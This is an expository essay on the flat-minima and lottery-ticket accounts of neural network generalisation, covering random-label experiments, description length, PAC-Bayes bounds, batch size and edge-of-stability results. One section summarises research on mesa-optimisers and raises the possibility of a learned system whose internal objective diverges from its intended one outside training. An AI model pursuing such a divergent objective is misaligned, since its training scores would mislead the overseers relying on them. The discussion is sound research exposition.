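# Flat minima and lottery tickets: two accounts of why overparameterised networks generalise

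## The question both accounts try to answer

An overparameterised neural network has enough adjustable numbers to fit its training data in many different ways. Most of these would fail on new data, yet ordinary training usually finds one that works, and researchers disagree about why. Two well-known explanations are flat minima and lottery tickets. The flat-minima account dates from the 1990s and concerns the shape of the error surface around the solution. The lottery-ticket account dates from 2018 and concerns small networks inside large ones.

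### Training and test error

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. An image classifier, for instance, takes in pixel values, passes them through several layers of weights, and puts out a score for each possible label. Training is the search for weights that give good scores on a set of examples with known answers. For each example $i$, a loss $f_i(w)$ measures the mismatch between the network's output at weights $w$ and the right answer. The training loss is the average over all $M$ examples:

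$$f(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(w)$$

Gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. A gradient over the whole data set is expensive, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch $B_k$:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \, \frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{i \in B_k} \nabla f_i(w_k)$$

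Here $\alpha_k$ is the step size. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 examples as the typical batch size. Each batch is a different sample, so the steps are noisy.

The purpose of lowering a network's training loss is to lower its test error, the share of mistakes it makes on examples not used in training. A network generalises if it does nearly as well on those examples as on the training set.

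The classical view is that making a network larger improves its performance on new data up to a point, then worsens it. A network with too few weights cannot capture the pattern, and one with too many fits noise in its training data. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) looked for that turning point by training networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and adding hidden units. Thirty-two units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as they added more, when the classical view predicts it should have risen. They noted that the vast majority of a large network's weight settings with zero training error would overfit badly, so the optimisation had to be leading to an unusual one.

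### The random-label experiment

A sharper demonstration came from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and trained each network twice. One run used the correct labels. For the other they replaced every label with a random one, which destroys any relation between image and label, and left the network and the training settings alone. These are their results with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off:

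| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With random labels, the networks memorised all or nearly all of the training set but scored at chance level on the test set, which is 10 per cent for ten classes. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The result also held on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images and 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels and scored 0.11 per cent on the test set. With true labels, again without safeguards, the same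 network scored 59.80 per cent on the test set.

The two Inception runs on CIFAR-10 use the same architecture and training procedure, but their test accuracies differ by 76 percentage points. The number of parameters, like any quantity that depends only on the architecture, is the same in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference.

More refined measures fail for the same reason. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. A coin toss labels each training input +1 or −1, and each function in the class, whose outputs are also +1 or −1, is scored by the average of label times output, so a perfect match scores 1. The complexity is the best score in the class, averaged over all possible tosses. If the class can match nearly any labelling, the complexity is close to 1 and the resulting guarantee is empty. The VC dimension, roughly the largest number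 of points that a class can label in every possible way, has the same problem. Uniform stability, which measures how sensitive the training procedure is to the replacement of one example, does not depend on the labels.

The safeguards, known as regularisers, do not seem to be the main cause either. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet the full set of regularisers added about 18 points, but the network without them still did far better than chance. The ImageNet network also fitted 91.18 per cent of its random labels even when trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

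Memorising on this scale does not require a large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can assign any values to $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, where they land at separate points, and sets one threshold just below each point. That leaves $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknown output weights. Their matrix is triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so a solution always exists. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 2,352 numbers, the formula gives about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

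Counting bits also shows how much spare capacity these networks have. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes amount to about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight of the small Inception network. Later studies measured much higher storage capacities in other networks. The small transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) stored about 0.78 bits per parameter when trained on random labels, and the language models in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) stored between 3.5 and 3.6. The comparison is loose because the architectures and tasks differ, but in both studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Parameter count is therefore a measure of how much a network could memorise, but a poor guide to whether it will generalise when the data have a pattern.

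Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these results never required anyone to rethink generalisation. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably. Some long-standing theory is also based on the simplicity of individual solutions rather than the size of the whole class, so the ability to fit noise does not count against a model. Wilson makes a good case that neural networks are less peculiar than people supposed, but this leaves open where a network's preference for simple solutions comes from, and whether flatness or small subnetworks have anything to do with it.

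### Inductive bias and the loss landscape

Inductive bias is the general name for whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. Wilson's running example is a high-order polynomial, $\sum_j w_j x^j$, with a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ (where $\gamma > 1$) that is heavier on higher powers. If the data points lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves pass through all of them, but the straight line has the smallest penalty. Here the modeller writes the bias into the loss. A deep network trained without regularisers has no such penalty, so its bias must come from the architecture, the starting weights or SGD.

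A model with two weights can show how an algorithm supplies a bias. Suppose the model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with inputs (2, 1) and correct answer 5. The loss is $(2w_1 + w_2 - 5)^2$. Plotted as height above the plane of possible weights, the loss forms a surface called the loss landscape. Here it is a straight valley whose floor is the line $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$. The weights (2, 1), (0, 5) and (3, −1) all lie on the floor and fit the example perfectly, but for a new input (1, 3) they predict 5, 15 and 0.

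Gradient descent from (0, 0) can only move the weights along the direction (2, 1), because every gradient is a multiple of that vector. With small steps, the weights settle at (2, 1), the point on the valley floor nearest the start, even though the loss has no term that penalises large weights. Zhang and colleagues derived the general result that, in a linear model, SGD that starts from zero and fits the data ends at the solution with the smallest norm, or shortest weight vector. They also found that this explains rather little about generalisation. On MNIST, a preprocessing step raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

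The steepness of the valley walls is the landscape's curvature, and the Hessian records it. This is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which in the example is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 10 and 0. Each eigenvalue is the curvature in one direction. A move of length $\delta$ away from a minimum in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$. Straight across the valley the eigenvalue is 10, so a move of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss. Along the floor the eigenvalue is 0 and the loss does not change. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if the loss rises quickly. A network with a million weights has a million eigenvalues, so researchers usually measure sharpness with a single number, such as the largest eigenvalue or the sum of all the eigenvalues (the trace).

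The toy model's Hessian does not depend on the weights, so the loss is equally curved at every point on the valley floor, and curvature can't be used to choose between (2, 1) and (0, 5). The same is true of linear models in general. In a real network with several layers, however, the weights multiply one another and some minima are much sharper than others, which makes an explanation by flatness possible.

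### Two accounts, two questions

The flat-minima account goes back to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which describes a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region need only low precision, so they can be written in a few bits, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a network with a short description should generalise well. Keskar and colleagues proposed that training ends in these regions because the noise in small-batch SGD pushes the weights out of sharp valleys and lets them settle in flat ones.

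*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) introduced the lottery-ticket account. Its hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialised network contains a winning ticket, a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network when trained alone from its original starting weights. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD finds and trains such a subnetwork, though they called this untested. If so, a bigger network would train more easily because it is more likely to contain a winning ticket.

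People often conflate two questions here. The first, about trainability, is why training reaches a low loss at all. This is not obvious, because minimising the training error is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case) even for a network with three hidden units, as Neyshabur and colleagues point out. The second, about generalisation, is why the particular low-loss solution that training finds works on new data. The random-label experiment separates the two, because optimisation succeeded in both runs and generalisation in only one. A proof that an optimiser converges may therefore give no information about generalisation, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes. Zhang and colleagues went a little further and concluded that the two must have different causes. That seems slightly too strong. Easy optimisation is clearly not sufficient for generalisation, but a common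 factor such as network size could still contribute to both.

The flat-minima account addresses generalisation first and largely assumes low training loss. In one comparison by Keskar and colleagues, a deep network on CIFAR-10 reached 99.99 per cent training accuracy with both small and large batches, but its test accuracy was 89.24 per cent with small batches and 87.26 per cent with large ones. Flatness is supposed to explain this gap. The lottery-ticket conjecture addresses trainability first. Frankle and Carbin offered it to explain why dense networks are easier to train than sparse ones, and treated the good test accuracy of their winning tickets as a separate observation. Both accounts could therefore be true. To explain generalisation, the lottery-ticket conjecture needs a further claim, for instance that the subnetwork is simple and that simple networks generalise.

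The question is still open. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe the causal role of flatness as debated and test a different idea, that good solutions take up more of weight space than bad ones.

### Compressible and agent-like solutions

Both accounts point towards solutions with short descriptions, because a flat minimum needs few bits per weight and a winning ticket has few weights. The description length of a trained network is the number of bits needed to write it down well enough to reproduce its performance, and a network is compressible if that number is far below the size of its raw weights. The theoretical measure is the length of the shortest program that produces the network. Nobody can compute that in general, so, as Wilson explains, researchers use the size of a compressed file as an upper bound.

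A claim that a network is compressible needs a number, because even a network that has only memorised its training labels could in principle be compressible, though less so than one that had found a pattern. The weights of the small Inception network take up about 53 million bits when stored at 32 bits each. A copy that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot be compressed much below 166,000 bits, because anyone with the images could use it to recover the labels, and random labels do not compress. That minimum is still only about a third of one per cent of the raw size.

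A short description might describe many kinds of mechanism. An agent-like solution works by search, planning or the pursuit of a goal, rather than by a collection of separate rules. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the most careful definition in this area in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. SGD is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for weights that give a low loss. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, for example because it predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

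Whether a system meets the definition depends on its internal structure, and its behaviour alone does not settle the question. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not meet the definition because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. The paper generally excludes ordinary image classifiers too. It also suggests a link to compression, because a procedure for finding good actions can be much shorter than a list of those actions.

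Hubinger and colleagues warn that if training favours agent-like solutions, a system could run a powerful search its programmers never intended. The system's objective might also match the intended one throughout training but differ from it in new situations, in which case good training scores would be weak evidence of safe behaviour later.

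## 1993 to 2018: Flat minima as short descriptions

The flat-minima account began as an argument about the length of a message. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender who has the training inputs and their correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network and transmits its weights, then adds a correction for each example on which the network is slightly off. From these the receiver can reconstruct every output exactly. The length of the whole message is

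$$\text{bits for the weights} + \text{bits for the corrections}$$

The minimum description length principle, which comes from statistics, is to choose the model that makes this sum smallest.

A network that has memorised its training set needs no corrections, but its weights must then contain as much information as the outputs. Hinton and van Camp held that a network generalises well when its weights contain much less information than the outputs. If a network reproduces all 166,000 bits of the CIFAR-10 labels but its weights take only 20,000 bits to describe, it can't have stored the labels one by one. It must have learned some regularity that links images to labels, and a regularity that holds for 50,000 images will probably hold for a new one too.

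The number of bits needed to describe a weight depends on how precise the weight has to be. The simplest scheme rounds every weight to the same fine grid and gives shorter codes to values near zero. Under a Gaussian code, the code length grows with the square of the weight, so minimising it gives ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp called using the same fine grid for every weight a "terrible waste of bits", because a network may predict just as well when many of its weights are only roughly right.

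They proposed noisy weights instead. Training adjusts a mean and a variance for each weight, so the result is a Gaussian distribution $Q$ rather than a single value. Sender and receiver have agreed beforehand on another Gaussian, $P$. The sender uses some random bits to pick a precise value $w$ from $Q$ and transmits it with a code based on $P$, at a cost of $-\log P(w)$ plus a constant for the grid. Once the receiver has all the outputs, he can rerun the training algorithm, recover $Q$, and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits, $-\log Q(w)$ plus the same constant, have travelled free of charge and count as a refund. The average net cost is

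$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \int Q(w)\,\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\,dw$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. Up to a point, a weight with more noise takes fewer bits to send, but the noise also makes the corrections longer, and training has to balance the two.

### From curvature to bits

In 1994, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* connected the precision of the weights to the shape of the loss landscape. They drew the largest possible box around each acceptable setting of the weights such that the error stays tolerable throughout the box. If weight $i$ can move by $\Delta w_i$ either way, describing the weights takes $\sum_i -\log \Delta w_i$ bits, up to a constant, so a wider box gives a shorter description.

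For a quadratic loss the number of bits follows directly from the curvature. In a direction of curvature $c$, a tolerated increase of $e$ means that $\tfrac{1}{2}c\delta^2$ can be at most $e$, so the weight may move by

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{2e}{c}}$$

in either direction, so any value in an interval of width $2\delta$ will do. Suppose the weight could have been anywhere in a range of width $r$ before training. That range contains $r/2\delta$ such intervals, and naming the right one takes

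$$\log_2\frac{r}{2\delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{r^2c}{8e} \text{ bits}$$

or none if the interval covers the whole range. Take $e = 0.01$ and a range from −1 to 1, so $r = 2$. With a curvature of 200, the weight may move by 0.01, there are 100 intervals, and the cost is about 6.6 bits. With a curvature of 0.02, it may move by 1, a single interval spans the range, and the cost is zero. Each fourfold increase in curvature adds one bit.

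Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later gave an explicit code of this kind. It repeatedly halves the range, writing a 1 or a 0 for the half that contains the weight, until the remaining piece lies inside the tolerated interval. For a weight of 0.3 with a tolerance of 0.01, this takes eight halvings. That is more than 6.6 because the halves rarely line up with the interval.

In a network with many weights, the bits needed to describe each weight add up, so the description length depends on the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, unlike the usual measures of sharpness. A minimum with one direction of curvature 200 and a million perfectly flat ones has a large top eigenvalue, but its description takes only about 7 bits. The length also depends on how the tolerated increase is divided among the directions, and the largest box gives each an equal share. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber imposed a similar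 condition, that every weight's permitted movement should disturb the output equally. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, repeats their point that flatness without this condition does not ensure a short description.

Because the boxes' edges run parallel to the weight axes, box volume tends to overstate the description length when weights depend on one another. In the two-weight valley with floor $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$, changing either weight alone moves the network off the floor. With $e = 0.01$, the first weight can move by only 0.05 if the second is fixed, and the second by only 0.1 if the first is fixed. A code that treats the weights separately uses bits to specify both precisely, although only the combination $2w_1 + w_2$ matters.

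Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned the idea into a training method, flat minimum search, which runs gradient descent on the training error plus a multiple of the bit count. In one test, networks with 20 hidden units learned from 200 noisy points to decide whether a point's first coordinate was above zero. Because of noise in the data, the lowest achievable error was 9.27 per cent. Ten conventionally trained networks had errors 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this minimum, while ten trained with flat minimum search were at most 0.25 points above it. The method had effectively switched off all but one of the hidden units. On predictions of the German stock index, it did up to 63 per cent better than the best competing method, though one of the stock data sets had only 24 training examples. The experiments suggest that looking for flat minima can help, at least in tiny networks like these.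 But because the method explicitly penalised long descriptions, they don't show whether ordinary training finds flat minima.

### Large and small batches

Keskar and colleagues took up that question two decades later. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10 per cent of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. They trained both versions with ADAM, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, until the loss stopped improving. They averaged each result over five random starting points.

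To measure sharpness, they looked for the highest loss in a small box around the solution, in which each weight $w_i$ may move by up to $0.001(|w_i|+1)$:

$$\text{sharpness} = 100 \times \frac{\max_{\text{box}} f - f(w)}{1 + f(w)}$$

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Gap (points) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
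| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 0.22 | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 4.57 | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 2.78 | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 1.98 | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 3.13 | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 5.27 | 12.83 | 421.84 |

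The large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate than the small-batch solution in all six cases. But the accuracy gap did not consistently grow with sharpness across networks. The deep CIFAR-10 network had the sharpest large-batch solution and the second-smallest gap. Around the sharp minima, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, for example 5 per cent of the dimensions, and stayed fairly flat elsewhere.

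Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the gradient. The variance of a batch gradient is roughly proportional to one over the batch size, so a batch of 5,000 has about a twentieth of the variance of a batch of 256. They argued that large-batch training has too little noise to leave a sharp valley once it enters one. Their warm-start experiment fits this explanation. They trained with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the data), saved the weights after each epoch, and continued training from each saved point with large batches. Large-batch training reached sharp solutions with poor accuracy when the switch came after only a few epochs, but flat, accurate ones when it came later.

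One of their results fits the explanation poorly. When they enlarged the image data sets with shifted, rotated and mirrored copies, the large-batch version of the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26 per cent accuracy, slightly above the small-batch version's 89.82 per cent, yet its sharpness was still 468.65. A network at a much sharper minimum, at least on this measure, can therefore generalise just as well.

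Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch. One epoch of CIFAR-10 has about 195 updates with batches of 256 but 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that the accuracy gap seemed to persist even when training continued until the loss stopped falling. But *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later experiments that traced the gap to too few updates and closed it by adjusting the number. On ImageNet, batches of up to 8,192 images did not reduce accuracy when the step size was scaled up in proportion to the batch and training began with a gradual warm-up. Networks trained with large batches therefore do not have to generalise worse, and any effect of batch size depends on the step size and the length of training.

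### A bound on test error

The step from a short description to good generalisation had so far rested on a principle. The PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turns it into a theorem. The theorem is about a randomised network, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution $Q$ for each prediction. With probability at least $1-\tau$ over the choice of $m$ training examples, every such $Q$ satisfies

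$$E(Q) \le \hat{E}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(m/\tau)}{2(m-1)}}$$

$E(Q)$ is the expected error on new data and $\hat{E}(Q)$ is the average error on the training set. $P$ is a distribution over weights that must be fixed without looking at the training data, whereas $Q$ may depend on the data in any way. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is Hinton and van Camp's message length, now measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The term $\ln(m/\tau)$ grows with the confidence required of the bound and is usually small. Because the total is divided by $m-1$, a given description length loosens the bound less when there are more training examples.

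Flatness enters through the divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussians with means $\mu_P, \mu_Q$ and standard deviations $\sigma_P, \sigma_Q$, each weight contributes

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2 + (\mu_Q-\mu_P)^2}{2\sigma_P^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Noise of size $\sigma_Q$ in a direction of curvature $c$ raises the expected loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}c\sigma_Q^2$. If the loss may rise by 0.01, a curvature of 200 allows $\sigma_Q = 0.01$ and a curvature of 0.02 allows $\sigma_Q = 1$. When $\sigma_P = 1$ and the means coincide, the first direction adds 4.1 nats (5.9 bits) to the KL divergence and the second adds nothing, much as in the calculation with intervals. The divergence also grows with the distance between the means, so it can still be large for a flat minimum far from the centre of $P$.

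Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated the bound for networks with far more weights than examples. Earlier bounds for such networks were vacuous, meaning that they allowed an error of 100 per cent or more. Dziugaite and Roy used 55,000 MNIST images with two labels, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9. They trained each network with SGD, centred $P$ on the random starting weights, and placed a Gaussian $Q$ around the trained ones. Then they adjusted the mean and variance of every weight to make the bound as small as possible, which amounts to mapping the region of good solutions around the one SGD had found. These are three of their seven results:

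| Network | Weights | KL (nats) | Test error of randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | Vacuous |

For the first network, the divergence divided by the number of examples is about 0.094. With a training error of 2.8 per cent, the square-root formula would give a bound of 24 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy reported 16.1 per cent because they evaluated a tighter version of the theorem. The divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, and 55,000 binary labels contain at most 55,000 bits, so the network meets Hinton and van Camp's condition. The network trained on random labels needs about 290,000 bits, so it does not. The bound grows slowly with network size, rising by six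 percentage points when the number of weights increased fivefold.

This is good evidence that these SGD solutions lie in large regions of low error, and such a region is enough to guarantee some generalisation. But the guarantee is loose, at about five to six times the measured error. It also applies to the randomised network, not the original, although the original weights stayed well inside the region. The experiments covered only fully connected networks on an easy task. Dziugaite and Roy did not claim to have shown why SGD ends up in such regions, or whether their volume alone explains its success.

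### Step size and the edge of stability

Besides noise, the size of the steps can keep gradient descent out of sharp minima. Consider a single direction with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is $cx$, so a step of size $\alpha$ gives

$$x_{k+1} = (1 - \alpha c)\,x_k$$

The distance shrinks only if $1-\alpha c$ lies between −1 and 1, that is, if

$$c < \frac{2}{\alpha}$$

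A step size of 0.1 therefore allows curvature up to 20. At a curvature of 19, each step carries the weight past the minimum to a point 10 per cent closer on the other side. At 21 it lands 10 per cent further away each time, and after 50 steps it is over a hundred times as far from the minimum as at the start. Doubling the step size to 0.2 halves the maximum curvature to 10.

Gradient noise makes it harder still to stay in a valley close to this limit. Suppose the noise has variance $s^2$ whatever the curvature. The variance $V$ of the weight's position then levels off where $V = (1-\alpha c)^2V + \alpha^2s^2$, and the average excess loss is

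$$\tfrac{1}{2}cV = \frac{\alpha s^2}{2(2-\alpha c)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the excess is $0.025s^2$ in a nearly flat valley, $0.05s^2$ at a curvature of 10, and $0.5s^2$ at 19. In this simple model, the excess differs little between valleys well below the limit of $2/\alpha = 20$, but rises steeply near it. A batch twenty times larger divides $s^2$ by 20, which reduces the excess at a curvature of 19 to the small batch's level in a nearly flat valley. Large-batch training could therefore remain in places that small-batch training would leave. However, the limit $2/\alpha$ is for plain gradient descent and does not carry over directly to the ADAM runs of Keskar and colleagues.

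*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports experiments in which networks crossed the limit but neither diverged nor jumped to a much flatter region and stayed there. As gradient descent lowered the loss, sharpness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rose until it crossed $2/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Training became unstable, but sharpness stopped rising and the loss continued to fall over the long run. When the experimenters then cut the step size, which raised the limit, sharpness immediately began to increase again and stopped only at the new limit. This regime is called the edge of stability.

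A loss with two weights, $\tfrac{1}{2}yx^2$ with $y$ positive, shows how an unstable process can correct itself. Here $y$ is the curvature across a valley whose floor is at $x = 0$. The updates are

$$x \leftarrow (1-\alpha y)\,x, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha x^2$$

With starting values of $\alpha = 0.1$, $y = 20.5$ and $x = 0.1$, the curvature is just above 20, so $x$ swings from side to side with growing amplitude. Every swing also reduces $y$, and larger swings reduce it faster. When $x$ reaches about 0.7, $y$ drops below 20 and the swings die away. The weights settle with a curvature of about 19.5. In a real network, further training would push the curvature up again and the cycle would repeat.

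In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour as a neural network and proved that, for a large region of starting points, the final sharpness lies just below $2/\alpha$. In other well-understood problems, such as matrix factorisation, training can also survive high curvature, but the final sharpness is often further below $2/\alpha$. Theorists are still working on the general case. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) approaches it using the mathematics of systems whose long-run behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold.

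In the 2021 experiments, gradient descent moved towards sharper regions rather than flatter ones until the step size stopped it. The step size therefore limits curvature, but the limit is only on the largest eigenvalue, while description length depends on all of them. With a step size of 0.1 and the earlier tolerance and range, a network with the maximum stable curvature in every direction would need about 5 bits per weight, or 5 million bits for a million weights. For a short description, most directions would have to be much flatter than the stability condition requires.

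### Whether the flattest solutions generalise

Even if training reaches flat minima, a theory of generalisation must also show that these minima generalise well. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar proved this for a restricted case in *Flatness and Generalization* (2026). Their networks have two layers and use activations such as ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The inputs are Gaussian, the number of examples $n$ equals the number of input dimensions, and the correct output depends on only a few directions of the input.

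They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. For a network $h(w,x)$ that fits every example perfectly under squared loss, the trace is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_w h(w,x_i)\|^2$$

so it measures how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the weights. Vardhan and colleagues first considered networks that fit the data but whose first-layer weights point in the wrong directions. For ReLU, the trace of such a network is at least about $\sqrt{n}$ times the minimum, or roughly 100 times for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They then showed that if the outputs have little noise and the network can approximate the true function well, every solution within a constant factor of the minimum trace has a small test error.

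Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing its predictions, which had seemed to make any link between flatness and generalisation meaningless. Vardhan and colleagues' first result addresses this objection by proving that rescaling cannot make these bad solutions as flat as the flattest ones. The theorem covers only solutions near the minimum sharpness, so it does not imply that the flatter of two ordinary solutions is better. Other researchers have constructed data sets with discrete inputs on which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. Vardhan and colleagues also did not show that SGD reaches the flattest solutions, so their theorem only partly explains why trained networks generalise.

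### Predictions of the account

If the account is right, small random changes to the weights of a network that generalises well should barely raise its loss, and the same changes should raise the loss more in a network that generalises worse. Coarse rounding of the weights should also be possible, since the short description comes from their low precision. Larger steps should lead to lower maximum curvature, and smaller batches should lead to flatter solutions at the same step size. If flatness causes generalisation, test accuracy should improve as flatness increases, provided training runs long enough for a fair comparison.

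The account does not predict that weights can be deleted. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, whereas flatness guarantees only that changes within the tolerance are harmless. A weight of 5 with a tolerance of 1 can take any value from 4 to 6, but zero is outside that range. A flat direction also often involves several weights at once. In the two-weight valley, the solution (2, 1) lies on a flat floor, yet setting the second weight to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1, and setting the first to zero raises it to 16. Removing the second weight without raising the loss requires changing the first to 2.5. Flat minimum search did switch off units, but it had an explicit penalty on description length that ordinary SGD lacks.

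## 2017 to 2026: Tests of whether flatness causes generalisation

A network's sharpness can change enormously while its predictions stay exactly the same, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Two weights are enough to see why. Let a network compute $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ and train it on a single example, with input 1 and correct output 1. For positive $b$ the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, so every pair of weights with $ab = 1$ fits the example perfectly. At those points the Hessian is

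$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $a^2+b^2$ and 0, so the trace and the largest eigenvalue are both $a^2+b^2$. That is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (0.1, 10). Yet both networks output $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so they make the same errors on any test set.

The same holds for ReLU networks of any size. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, it can raise many eigenvalues at once.

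Other definitions of flatness also have problems. Around (1, 1), the highest loss in the small box that Keskar and colleagues searched is about 0.000008, which gives a sharpness of 0.0008. At (0.001, 1000), the box is wide enough to include a first weight of zero, where the loss is 0.5, so the sharpness is at least 50. Defining flatness as the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum has the opposite problem, because it makes every minimum on the curve $ab = 1$ infinitely flat. These minima all belong to one region, which gets thinner as it runs out along the axes, but so slowly that its area is infinite.

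Flatness also depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-8)^2$ has a curvature of 1 everywhere. Writing $w = s^3$ and training $s$ instead gives the same trained model, but the curvature at the minimum, $s = 2$, is 144.

### Replies to the rescaling argument

One reply is that SGD may never reach the rescaled points. In the example, the gradient is $(ab-1)b$ for the first weight and $(ab-1)a$ for the second. A small step of size $\alpha$ changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ by the same amount, about $-2\alpha(ab-1)ab$, so the difference between them stays nearly constant during training. To end at (0.1, 10), training would have to start from weights whose squares already differ by about 100. The step size is also an obstacle, because a step of 0.1 is stable only up to a curvature of 20. The rescaling argument proves that sharpness alone cannot determine test error, but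 sharper solutions could still generalise worse among those that training finds.

Another reply is to measure sharpness differently. Adaptive sharpness allows each weight to move in proportion to its size. For small random movements, the average rise in loss is then proportional to

$$\sum_i H_{ii}\,w_i^2$$

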